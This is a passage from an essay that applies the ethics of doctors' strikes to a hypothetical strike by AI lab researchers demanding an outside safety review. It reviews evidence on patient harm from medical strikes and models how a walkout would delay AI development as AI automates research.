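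These objections are good when a strike mostly harms the strikers, but weaker when it harms patients, because a symbolic strike does little for a patient whose operation is cancelled. The 200 researchers cause the public little immediate harm, so their strike can be justified without very good odds of success. Managers could also grant their demand in an afternoon. Whether managers would need to grant it depends on how well the other 300 could start the run without the strikers.

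A strike that wins the review may still not make anyone safer, because the company could train the model even if the reviewers found a serious fault. The researchers could ask the company to commit in advance to acting on the findings, but managers would be less likely to agree to this larger concession.

Under the last-resort criterion, doctors must try less disruptive methods, such as advocacy and open dissent, before they strike. Other writers in Essex and Weldon's review ask for repeated efforts to negotiate in good faith. Brunning wonders why workers should wait if a strike is known to be effective, especially when safety is at stake and the employer may be using talks to stall. Essex would allow a strike as a first option if it was likely to end the dispute quickly.

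Timing matters more for a training run than for most hospital disputes. If the researchers spend three months in meetings and the run starts in the second month, they have exhausted their alternatives too late. They should still ask managers for the review first, but set a deadline for an answer. If managers reply that training is safe and only releasing the model is dangerous, the researchers could train it and refuse to help release it. That would be less disruptive, and they should accept it unless they have reason to think the model could do harm during training or internal use.

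Essex would replace Selemogo's six criteria with two conditions. A strike must concern some injustice, unfairness or threat to health, and its risks must be proportionate to its demands. Everything else, including the alternatives and the likely length of the strike, helps people judge whether it meets those conditions. This more flexible test would avoid condemning a good strike on a technicality. But people who are sure of their cause tend to underestimate the risks of their own actions. For researchers deciding in private, the longer list has the advantage of including questions they might prefer to skip.

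### Authority and announcement

Selemogo thinks a union or medical association should have to authorise any strike, so that a few militant doctors cannot act in the name of a profession that disagrees with them. The body must let its members take part in decisions, and its decision should reflect the view of most doctors. He accepts that this criterion cannot apply where no such body exists.

Brunning points out that health workers usually meet this condition easily because they strike through recognised unions. AI researchers usually have no union, and the 200 strikers are a minority of the lab's 500 capability researchers. They could ask all 500 to vote, but it is not obvious that they should return to work if they lost. They withhold only their own labour and can say that they speak for nobody else. But if their absence stops the run, they have made a decision for 300 colleagues who disagree.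 The demand for an outside review partly makes up for this, because people who are neither strikers nor managers would judge the danger, provided neither side alone chooses the reviewers.

Of the six criteria, a formal declaration is the easiest to apply to AI research. In medicine it gives patients time to stock up on medication or book appointments elsewhere, and it requires strikers to explain why their cause is just and why nothing milder would work. The public needs the same explanation from AI researchers, though it does not need time to prepare for a delayed training run. The criterion therefore rules out the undetected research strike that some DeepMind staff have considered. The 200 may be unable to reveal confidential details of the model, but they can name the review they want and state when they will return to work.

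Selemogo's criteria don't consider whether health workers share responsibility for the situation they would be striking against. Brunning adds that workers who helped cause a bad situation, for example by endorsing cuts, may have a stronger obligation to strike against it than colleagues who opposed the cuts all along. By the same reasoning, capability researchers who built the lab's earlier models have less excuse than new recruits for staying out of a justified strike.

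### Political strikes

A political strike targets public policy or the use of a product rather than the strikers' own pay and conditions. In *Strikes and the National Health Service*, Dworkin (1977) wrote that the British public had understood strikes over pay and conditions but was bewildered by the new "political element". According to Essex and Weldon, he also feared that strikes could teach people a general habit of disobedience and upset the country's political balance.

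Selemogo's criteria leave little room for political strikes, because the cause must be public health and hatred of the government is not an acceptable motive. Essex and Brunning both answer with the example of Myanmar, where doctors stopped work after the army seized power in 2021. Many of them set up secret clinics so they could refuse to work for the regime without abandoning their patients. Essex thinks the strike was justified on balance, despite substantial risks to patients and doctors.

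Myanmar is an easy case for defenders of political strikes because its people could not vote the generals out. Doctors in democracies have also held political strikes, some for worse purposes. In 2006 doctors in India struck for three weeks against a government plan to admit more people from low castes to state-funded colleges. Doctors in Saskatchewan in 1962 and Ontario in 1986 struck to keep the right to charge patients extra. Essex reports that both Canadian strikes failed and thinks they opposed a fairer health system. A general right to strike over policy would protect these doctors as well as the ones in Myanmar, which is why the aim of a strike matters.

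The political theorist Alex Gourevitch offers a different foundation in *The Right to Strike* (2018). Strikers refuse to do a job yet insist that it is still theirs, which Gourevitch explains as a right to resist oppression. Most workers have to work for some employer to live, and once hired they must obey managers over whom they have little control. On his view, this oppression can justify even coercive tactics, such as occupying a factory or blocking its gates, where workers would otherwise have no real chance of winning.

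If the right to strike is a right to resist oppression, as Gourevitch argues, there is no obvious reason to limit it to disputes over pay, and the doctors of Myanmar have a very strong claim to it. AI researchers have a weaker claim because they are among the best-paid employees in the world and can usually find another job, so most have a reasonable alternative to obeying a particular manager. The argument would support a low-paid contractor at the same company much more strongly. Researchers can still object when managers order them to build something they think is dangerous, but their main objection is to the risk to everybody else. Unlike a cleaner striking for a living wage, they therefore need to show that the public has reason to want the strike.

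Whether the 200 are holding a political strike depends on their demand. They are now asking their own employer to change how it does its work, much as nurses do when they ask for safer staffing. If they refused to start the run until the government made outside reviews compulsory, the strike would become political, and the company could not end it by agreeing to the demand. Like the patients in the hostage argument, the company would lose something so that the strikers could put pressure on somebody else. It would have a real grievance if it had supported compulsory reviews, though it could hardly complain if it had lobbied against them.

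## Whether strikes by doctors and nurses harm patients

Whether a doctors' strike is proportionate depends partly on how many patients it harms, and researchers have tried to count them since the 1970s. Most studies compare deaths during a strike with deaths in the same hospitals or city at another time. Researchers can't assign strikes at random, so anything else that changed in those weeks, such as a flu outbreak, can distort the comparison.

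The best-known review is *Doctors' strikes and mortality* (2008), in which Cunningham and colleagues examined seven studies of five strikes between 1976 and 2003. The strikes lasted from nine days to seventeen weeks. In all seven studies, deaths stayed level or fell.

In early 1976, many doctors in Los Angeles County cut back their work for about a month over the cost of malpractice insurance. The death rate fell, then rose again once surgeons returned to their usual work, most likely because hospitals had postponed elective surgery (operations planned in advance). Every operation carries some risk of death, so postponing thousands of them prevents a few deaths in the short term. The lower death rate doesn't show that patients benefited overall, because a patient whose cancer spreads during the delay may die years later.

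Cunningham and colleagues gave other reasons too. Emergency care stayed open during all five strikes, and hospitals moved scarce staff to where patients needed them most. The strikes may also have been too short to show what happens when people can't see a doctor for a long time.

*The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 hospital studies covering about 1.8 million admissions. Patients were 9 per cent less likely to die in hospital during a strike, a relative risk of 0.91. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.31, so the true effect could be a fall of more than a third or a rise of nearly a third. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular strike. Essex and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and concluded only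 that it is possible for health workers to strike without raising mortality.

Fewer researchers have studied nonfatal harm. *The impact of strike action on patient morbidity* (Essex, Milligan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies of outcomes ranging from blood pressure control to rates of chlamydia. Three reported worse results during strikes, and the differences were small.

### Cover by senior doctors

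When doctors in England struck for 24 hours in June 2012 over their pensions, hospital managers protected urgent care by cutting back planned care. According to *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024*, planned admissions fell by 12.8 per cent that day, but emergency admissions fell by only 2.4 per cent. Hospitals cancelled 45.5 per cent more outpatient appointments than usual. The number of deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

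In early 2016 England's junior doctors, who are qualified but still training as specialists, struck on six days over four months. During the last strike they also withdrew from emergency care. Consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, covered the wards and treated emergencies. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had warned that patients would suffer. Deaths did not rise significantly, but some patients lost appointments and might well say they suffered.

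Having senior doctors cover for strikers can even make an emergency department work better. In one English hospital, patients moved through the department faster during strikes in March and April 2023, and the researchers attributed this mostly to the extra senior staff. Doctors in Hamilton, New Zealand, tested the same idea during a five-day strike in 2006. Experienced doctors probably order fewer tests and decide sooner whom to admit. But a consultant covering the emergency department has to miss her own clinic, so part of the harm falls on patients elsewhere.

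Strikes in the longer English dispute that began in December 2022 had led to about one million cancelled appointments by January 2024 and had cost around £1.5 billion by the end of 2023, according to *Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments*. Hospitals were cancelling roughly 12 million planned appointments and procedures a year for all reasons, so strikes accounted for a small share. In a survey, 66 per cent of people whose care was cancelled in 2023, for any reason, said the cancellation had affected their lives. Resident doctors, as junior doctors are now called, accepted a pay deal in September 2024 but have since gone back on strike.

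Doctors in England mostly strike for a few days at a time. A consultant can cover a junior doctor's night shifts for two days and catch up on her own work the following week, but she can't keep this up for a year.

### When nurses strike

American lawmakers kept hospitals outside collective bargaining law for three decades longer than other industries, partly because they feared that striking nurses would endanger patients. The best evidence that such strikes do endanger patients comes from New York State. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) compared 43 hospitals there where nurses struck between 1984 and 2004 with nearby hospitals where they did not. The 50 strikes lasted 32 days on average. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3 per cent more likely to die in hospital and 5.7 per cent more likely to return within 30 days of leaving. If 20 of every 1,000 patients would normally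 have died, a strike would have raised the number to about 24.

The comparison with hospitals that had no strike makes this study stronger than most in the meta-analysis. Patients were about as ill as usual and received about as much treatment, which suggests that the quality of nursing fell. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't, and the patients who needed the most nursing suffered most.

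A Danish study also suggests that strikes can harm patients. Nurses and other healthcare workers, but not doctors, struck for 60 days in 2008. *All-cause Mortality Due to Bacteremia during a 60-Day Non-Physician Healthcare Worker Strike* covers 598 people diagnosed with bacteria in their blood during the strike. Their risk of dying within 90 days was five percentage points higher than that of similar patients at other times between 2000 and 2015. Treatment changed over that period, though, so the strike may not explain the whole difference.

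Some nurses' strikes show no such effect. Deaths did not change significantly at a Boston emergency department that hired replacements for five days in 2017, or at an Ohio trauma centre that had prepared for a 63-day strike in 2019. Still, it makes sense that nurses are harder to cover for than junior doctors. Consultants can step back into a junior doctor's job, but hospitals have no similar reserve of senior nurses. Nurses are also with patients day and night, and are often the first to notice that someone is getting worse.

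### Deaths that hospitals do not record

Health workers in Mombasa County, Kenya, struck for 14 days in August 2014. Attendance at the county's largest hospital fell by 67.2 per cent and deaths there fell by 37.5 per cent, so the death rate among patients who came nearly doubled. Care may have got worse, or perhaps only the sickest people still came. Nobody can tell from the hospital's records what happened to the people who stayed away.

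Kenya had a much longer series of strikes soon afterwards. Doctors stopped work for 100 days from December 2016 and nurses for about 150 days from June 2017. Clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without a medical degree, struck for 20 days that autumn. *The impact of the nurses’, doctors’ and clinical officer strikes on mortality* (Kaguthi, Nduba and Adam, 2020) reports monthly deaths at four hospitals. Deaths fell during the doctors' strike and did not change significantly during the others. But the strikers had arranged almost no emergency care, and many public clinics and hospitals closed. Patients who could not pay for a private or church hospital may have died at home, where the hospital figures would not include them.

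A 2010 strike in Limpopo, South Africa, left even less emergency cover. For 20 days, only one hospital provided emergency care for the province's 5.5 million people, about 90 per cent of whom relied on public hospitals. At Polokwane Hospital, deaths rose as a share of admissions.

Researchers can avoid missing deaths at home by counting every death in an area. In Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, a research programme already tracked deaths among about 300,000 people, and overall mortality did not obviously change during six strikes totalling 128 days. Deaths in Jerusalem also did not rise during the Israeli doctors' strike of 1983. These results are reassuring, but studies of this size could easily miss a small effect. If five in every 1,000 people die in a normal year, Jerusalem's 340,000 residents would have had about 550 deaths in the 118 days of the strike, and twenty more would have been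 indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

### The South Korean walkout of 2024 and 2025

South Korea has fewer doctors per person than almost any other rich country. In February 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced that medical schools would admit 5,058 students a year instead of 3,058. Doctors objected that the schools could not train so many properly. They also expected the new graduates to avoid emergency medicine and paediatrics, which paid badly, and to push down wages in other specialties. Critics thought the doctors mainly wanted to protect their incomes.

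Around 20 February more than 10,000 trainee doctors, over 90 per cent of the total, handed in their resignations. Most medical students went on leave too. Major university hospitals depended on trainees for 30 to 40 per cent of their doctors, compared with about 10 per cent in Japan and the United States, according to *Impact of the South Korean government’s medical school expansion announcement*. Trainees worked more than 80 hours a week for little more than the minimum wage, so hospitals could not easily afford to replace them with specialists, even if they could find any.

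During disputes in 2000 and 2020, trainees kept working in emergency departments and intensive care. This time they left those as well, and the government had to arrange cover. It let nurses take on more tasks, opened the emergency rooms of military hospitals to the public and sent military doctors to civilian hospitals, according to Fortune (2024).

The government also tried to force the trainees back by ordering hospitals not to accept their resignations and threatening to suspend their licences. It dropped the threat in July, as ABC News' *South Korea will withdraw plan to suspend licenses of striking doctors* reported, and had already reduced the increase for 2025 from 2,000 places to about 1,500. Most trainees still refused to return.

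On 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law. His decree gave doctors who were on strike or had left their posts 48 hours to return to work or face punishment. Huh (2025), in *Halted medical education and medical residents’ training in Korea*, objected that no doctors were on strike by then, because the trainees had resigned. Parliament overturned martial law within hours and later impeached Yoon.

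In March 2025 the government offered to restore the old medical school intake of 3,058 from 2026 if trainees and students returned by the end of the month, according to Times Higher Education's *Korea offers to revoke medical school expansion to end strike* (2025). Few trainees returned, but the government restored the old intake in April anyway. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Is a breakthrough finally in sight in Korea's longest ever doctors' strike?* (2025) reports that 8,305 medical students had failed their year by May.

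The trainees went back on 1 September 2025, after Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, took office. The Star's *South Korean doctors end 18-month walkout in relief to hospitals* (2025) reports that they could return without penalty and that hospitals could exceed their official quotas to take them. The Star's *South Korea paves way for trainee doctors’ return to hospitals* (2025) reports that the August agreement also dealt with military service, which had threatened to interrupt the training of men who had resigned.

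The doctors won their main demand after 14 months, probably helped by the collapse of Yoon's presidency. The government has since found other ways to increase the number of doctors outside Seoul. In *South Korea's 490 Regional Doctor Seats Begin a Longer Route to Care* (2026), the outlet Breeze in Busan describes medical school places for students who agree to work in a region for ten years. In November the government chose two universities for new medical schools (Lee, 2026, *Korea to establish 2 new regional medical schools by 2030*). Former trainees who sued over the ban on accepting resignations lost their appeal in June, when the court called the ban reasonable (이, 2026, *"사직서 수리 금지로 손해" 주장한 전공의들 2심도 패소*).

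The damage also outlasted the dispute. Many senior doctors resigned as their workloads grew. The end of a strike doesn't bring such doctors back, and new specialists take years to train. Lim (2026), in *Regional hospital crisis deepens in Korea as staffing shortages persist*, reports that nine university hospitals outside Seoul filled 73.6 per cent of their beds in 2023 and 56.4 per cent in 2025.

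### What the walkout did to Korean patients

Xiang's *The physician strike in South Korea was associated with higher mortality*, the largest study of the walkout, covers 200 teaching hospitals and compares the walkout with the same months a year earlier. Admissions fell by 17.3 per cent and outpatient visits by 8.6 per cent. The share of admitted patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.39 percentage points, with the largest rise early in the walkout. If the walkout was responsible for the whole rise, it caused about 14,500 deaths across the study's 3.7 million hospital stays.

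It may have killed far fewer. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients normally die, and that hospitals turn away 173 of the 1,000, all of whom would have survived. Then 20 of the remaining 827 die, and the death rate rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent with no extra deaths. The patients in the two periods had similar ages and backgrounds, which counts against this explanation, but age and background don't show how ill each person was. Weekly deaths among everyone who used a hospital rose by about eight per 100,000, with a margin of error that extended down to zero.

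Records from individual hospitals suggest that the patients they admitted were sicker. Lee and Moon (2026), in *Changes in Patient Characteristics and Early Clinical Outcomes Among Emergency Department–Admitted Inpatients*, studied Severance Hospital in Seoul, where six-month emergency visits fell from 45,525 to 18,020. After adjusting for age and existing illnesses, they found that the odds of dying within 48 hours had risen by 81 per cent, while the odds of dying at any point during the stay had not risen significantly. But the hospital was also transferring more patients elsewhere, and its records would not include their deaths.

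*Impact of mass resident physician resignation on inpatient mortality and admissions* (2026) found that eight Catholic hospitals admitted 17.4 per cent fewer patients to four internal medicine departments in the year after the walkout began, and that the share who died stayed about the same. *The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) also found fewer admissions and no significant change in deaths on the island of Jeju, where patients could not easily travel to another large hospital.

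The clearest evidence of how the trainees' absence affected patients comes from heart surgery at one hospital near Seoul. *Impact of Residents' Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 422 operations in 2023 with 259 in the same months of 2024. The typical wait grew from 17 to 36 days. Deaths within 30 days of surgery did not rise significantly, but among patients who developed a serious complication, 14 of 137 (10 per cent) died in 2023 and 18 of 93 (19 per cent) in 2024. These numbers are small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Senior surgeons had always done the operations themselves, while trainees looked after patients afterwards. Two trainees had covered the ward and the intensive care unit before the walkout, and one consultant covered both after it.

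Care held up better in emergencies with a well-practised routine. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the Korean Medical–Political Conflict on Septic Shock Care*, followed 343 people with septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The death rate was 28.3 per cent before the walkout and 27.2 per cent during it, when specialists treated every patient themselves and the emergency department was half as crowded.

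Some harm happened before patients reached a hospital. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of the 2024 Resident Physician Work Stoppage on Acute Hemorrhagic Stroke* that people with bleeding in the brain typically took 138 minutes to reach a specialist hospital in Pohang during the stoppage, up from 92 before it. Those who arrived had recovered about as well after three months as earlier patients, but the study would not include anyone who died on the way.

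Estimates from politicians are less reliable. Kim Yoon, a member of parliament for the opposition Democratic Party, estimated that there were 3,136 extra deaths in the first six months. The Asia Business Daily's *3,136 Patients Who Died Without Receiving Timely Treatment* (2025) reports that his office found 4,098 extra deaths in long-term care hospitals and only 110 in the large hospitals where most trainees had worked, so there must have been fewer deaths than expected elsewhere. Long-term patients may have died because no large hospital would take them, but an ageing population could also explain much of the rise. His office also counted 375 more deaths in intensive care in February and March 2024 than a year earlier, but 331 of those were in February, when trainees were at work for most of the month.

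The 2024 walkout made it harder to get care. Large hospitals did 20 to 32 per cent fewer operations for five common cancers, and smaller hospitals made up only part of the shortfall. The walkout probably caused deaths too, though nobody knows whether there were hundreds or thousands. A month-long strike by Korean trainees in 2020, with emergency cover, had no measurable effect on deaths in emergency departments, so the likely explanations for any deaths in 2024 are the walkout's length and its lack of cover.

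### What an AI lab would have to keep running

Refusing to train a new model is most like postponing planned surgery. The benefits arrive later, and in the meantime nobody is exposed to the new model's risks. The delay still harms people, but it is hard to identify them. *Korea's 2024 reduction in medical research output amid physician residents' resignation* (Yoo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that Korean doctors published less medical research in 2024. Nobody can name the patients who will be worse off as a result.

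Staff who monitor existing models are more like the nurses in New York or the trainees on the heart ward. They watch for signs of trouble, and people could be hurt within hours if they are absent. A model might help a user break into a hospital's computers, or thieves might copy the model and remove its safeguards. Strikers who want to protect the public would have to keep this work going. The table sets out what emergency cover might include.

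| Work | What could happen if it stopped | During a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more powerful model | Benefits come later | Stops, once staff have saved the model and shut the run down safely |
| New features for existing models | Customers wait | Stops |
| Keeping existing models running | Hospitals and other users lose a service they depend on | Continues, with repairs only |
| Monitoring for misuse and misbehaviour | Harm goes unnoticed | Continues in full, including for models that only staff use |
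| Security | Outsiders steal a model or break into the company | Continues in full |
| Incident response | A small fault becomes a large one | Continues, with strikers on call |
| Safety tests of an unreleased model | The company may release it unchecked | Stops only if the company promises not to release it |

The case in the last row is the hardest to settle. If the testers stop work and the company releases the model anyway, the strike has made the public less safe. If they keep working, they help launch a model that their colleagues think nobody should have built. A written promise from the company not to release the model until the strike ends would solve the problem. Without one, the testers should probably keep testing.

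Covering essential work during a strike need not take many people. Suppose a lab needs four people on duty at all times to monitor its models and respond to incidents. That is 672 hours of work a week, or 17 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for illness, 20 people could do it, so if 60 normally share the work, 40 could strike. But the 20 would also need someone to call when a model behaves in a way they don't understand. The people who know the model best may be the capability researchers who trained it, so those researchers should promise to answer such calls.

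Managers might call every missed deadline an emergency to bring striking researchers back to work. English doctors and hospitals have faced a similar problem, and have agreed procedures for calling strikers back when cover fails. Researchers and managers could agree in advance that an emergency means a serious danger to people or to the security of a model, and name one person from each side to decide whether a case qualifies.

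Strikers should also hand over their work properly before they leave. At the Korean heart unit, the chief trainee spent a week handing over the trainees' work to the consultants. Strikers at an AI lab would need to write down each model's known faults and the steps for shutting it down, and make sure someone on duty has the authority to shut it down.

Counting incidents is a poor way to judge the cover during a strike. If half the monitoring staff stopped work, the number of recorded incidents might well fall, as deaths did at the hospital in Mombasa. A better check is to plant harmless test cases, such as a fake attempt at misuse, and compare how long staff take to notice them before and during the strike.

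Emergency cover is much harder to provide after a mass resignation. Korean trainees who resigned could in principle have returned to a ward to help, but someone who has left an AI lab cannot log in to its systems. Researchers who plan to resign together could ask colleagues in monitoring and security to stay, or leave in stages so that others have time to learn their jobs. Even strikers who keep their jobs may lose access, because a company that fears sabotage could lock them out. If they had offered to provide cover, the company would bear most of the blame for any gap in cover.

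Cover also gets worse as the people providing it tire. Korean consultants kept emergency departments open for 18 months, but the work led to exhaustion and resignations. A lab's 20 volunteers would be tired after ten weeks and more likely to miss a warning. Strikers should therefore set a date to review the cover, and send some people back if it is getting worse.

Good cover can make a strike by maintenance engineers too easy to ignore. This is much less of a problem for capability researchers, because their strike threatens the development of the next model rather than the operation of the current one.

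## Whether a walkout would slow AI development

A strike by capability researchers threatens to delay the next model, so much of its force depends on how long the delay would be. That depends on how replaceable the strikers are. A researcher is completely replaceable if her lab would finish the model on the same day without her, and irreplaceable if it would have to wait until she came back. Most researchers are somewhere in between.

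If a researcher walks out, her lab can hire someone else, a rival lab can build a similar model, or an AI system can do her job. Even if her employer would find her very hard to replace, her walkout may make almost no difference to the pace of AI development if a competitor is only two weeks behind.

### New hires

The pay of the most sought-after researchers suggests that they are nearly irreplaceable to their companies, but not necessarily that AI development would slow much without them. A company pays a researcher partly to keep her from working for a competitor. DeepMind's worry about attrition, which Steinhorn reported, is similarly ambiguous, since someone who leaves Google for Anthropic is still making AI more powerful.

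Labs are also used to absorbing new people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier labs doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. A lab that loses a fifth of its staff has to grow by a quarter to regain its old size, which takes two and a half to four months at that pace. But it would have grown during those months without a walkout too, so it stays a fifth smaller than it would have been unless it hires even faster.

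These figures include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. New hires also have to learn the lab's code and which ideas have already failed, so they are poor substitutes during a three-month strike but much better ones a year after a mass resignation.

### Rival labs

If the leading lab is a week ahead of the next one and a strike delays it by ten days, the second lab overtakes it, and the world's most powerful model arrives a week late instead of ten days. A strike at the second-place lab doesn't delay the most powerful model at all. This is why some organisers want a pledge that covers every lab.

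The example is a little exaggerated, because labs learn from each other's products and publications, so a delay at the leader can slow the labs that copy it. But there is no sign that rivals would choose to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviews the document that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. He reads it to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI.

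### A model of the delay

No lab publishes the figures one would need to calculate the delay, so the following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a lab's research output *Y* depends on its research labour *L* and its computing power *C*:

*Y* = √(*L* × *C*)

If a fifth of the staff leave and the lab keeps all its chips, output falls to √0.8, or 89.4 per cent, of its normal level. Over three months, the lab loses 10.6 per cent of its normal progress, or about ten days' worth.

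Output falls by less than a fifth because the remaining researchers can use the chips the strikers would have used. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training runs for its products and the rest on experiments, which leaves a lot to reassign. Managers would presumably drop the least promising experiments first.

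The square root is a reasonable guess. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, uses a similar formula in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. It considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour. Across that range, a fifth of staff leaving for three months would delay development by between 0.19 and 0.43 months.

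We can also estimate the exponent on labour from what a company spends. A company that spends its money well buys chips and labour until a further dollar on either adds the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that the exponent should then equal labour's share of the cost. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the delay at 0.22 months. This method only measures what the company believes its researchers contribute, which may be wrong.

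In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of people and chips between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when it can't at all.

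One study got two opposite answers about whether computing power can replace researchers. When it measured computing power directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means chips could replace people quite easily. But experiments have to get bigger as models do. When the study instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a lab could run, the elasticity was about zero, which means chips could hardly replace people at all. It is hard to choose between the two results, because the study had only 27 observations and had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training.

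If a fifth of the staff went on strike, the higher figure would barely change the delay, from 0.32 months to 0.31. The other result matters more, because if chips and people can't replace each other at all, the delay depends on which is scarcer. If researchers are queuing for chips, those who stay can keep every chip busy and the strike causes no delay, but if chips are sitting idle, the lab loses the full fifth of its progress, or 0.6 months.

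Other considerations mostly make the delay smaller:

- Redwood Research guesses that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, not from better methods. If the strike slows only the search for better methods, 0.32 months becomes 0.21.
- Redwood's exponent describes what happens when everyone works faster or slower. Adding people helps less than speeding up the people already there, since they have to coordinate, so losing people should also hurt less.
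- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives staff very little weight. In its model, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth in the length of tasks AI can do by about 45 per cent, even if labs keep hiring at the same rate. That leaves only about a tenth of the growth to hiring.
- The lab may catch up afterwards, because new chips keep arriving while the strikers are away. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original research path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If it goes on using half, it can make up some of the lost time.

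A walkout by a fifth of one lab's researchers would therefore probably delay its next model by days, and by less than three weeks even on assumptions that favour the strikers. A badly planned training run could cause as long a delay.

### When AI does part of the work

The model so far leaves out the work that AI systems do themselves. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its filing that Claude writes 90 per cent of its own code; the figure for September was slightly higher. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports a broader estimate, which put Claude's share of that work at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

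If AI supplies half of a lab's research labour and keeps running during the strike, losing a fifth of the people removes a tenth of the labour. Output falls to √0.9 of its normal level, or about 95%, and the delay over three months is 0.15 months, or about five days. The table gives the delay in months for other shares and exponents.

| Share of research labour that AI supplies | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
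|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 26 per cent | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Half | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 90 per cent | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Claude writes 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, but this does not show that the bottom row describes the company today. Writing code is only part of research, and people give AI many low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research warns that having AI do 90 per cent of the work is far less useful than having employees who work ten times as fast.

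A better question is how much faster the research goes. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated this from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

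If AI accounts for just over half of a doubling, progress is about 1.5 times as fast. In the square-root model, AI that supplies half of the labour makes research about 1.4 times as fast (√2). Half is therefore a fair but rough guess for AI's share of the research labour at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

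The calculation has a more serious problem. It treats Claude as a colleague who keeps working when the humans leave, but today's AI agents are closer to very powerful tools. Suppose each researcher runs ten agents and nobody else knows what they are for. If a fifth of the researchers walk out, their agents stop too, so a fifth of all labour is lost and the delay is back to 0.32 months. If the remaining researchers can take over those agents within a day, the delay is closer to 0.15 months.

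OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports a position between these. The company says it has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. A strike would be hard to work around if those people joined it, but not if it were limited to people who mostly carry out well-defined tasks.

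*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. As long as some tasks require people, adding AI agents doesn't make up for missing researchers. Automation can even give the few people who do those tasks more power for a time, because a much larger operation depends on their decisions. But each improvement in AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

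AI may soon be able to supply even the judgement that research requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of what to do next was at least as good as the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing what a lab should work on for a year, but much of research consists of these smaller choices.

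### How fast leverage is shrinking

In April 2026 Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work 1.55 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, that would speed up AI progress by about 18 per cent. Half a year later, METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. The two estimates used different methods, and METR's range goes down to 1.3 times, so some of the increase may not be real. The estimates still suggest that researchers had noticeably less leverage in autumn than in spring.

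In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, a walkout by a few hundred researchers would do little to slow its work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided the AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. The estimate divides the text the chips could generate in a day by the amount a model needs to do a day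 of a researcher's work. OpenAI would still need some of the chips for customers and experiments, but the rest could do far more work than the strikers had done.

There are reasons to expect slower change. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if one more point on a standard index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since early 2025, even if they accept Anthropic engineers' claim in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. They think the figure is rising. A shortage of chips for experiments or of good data could also keep human researchers valuable for longer.

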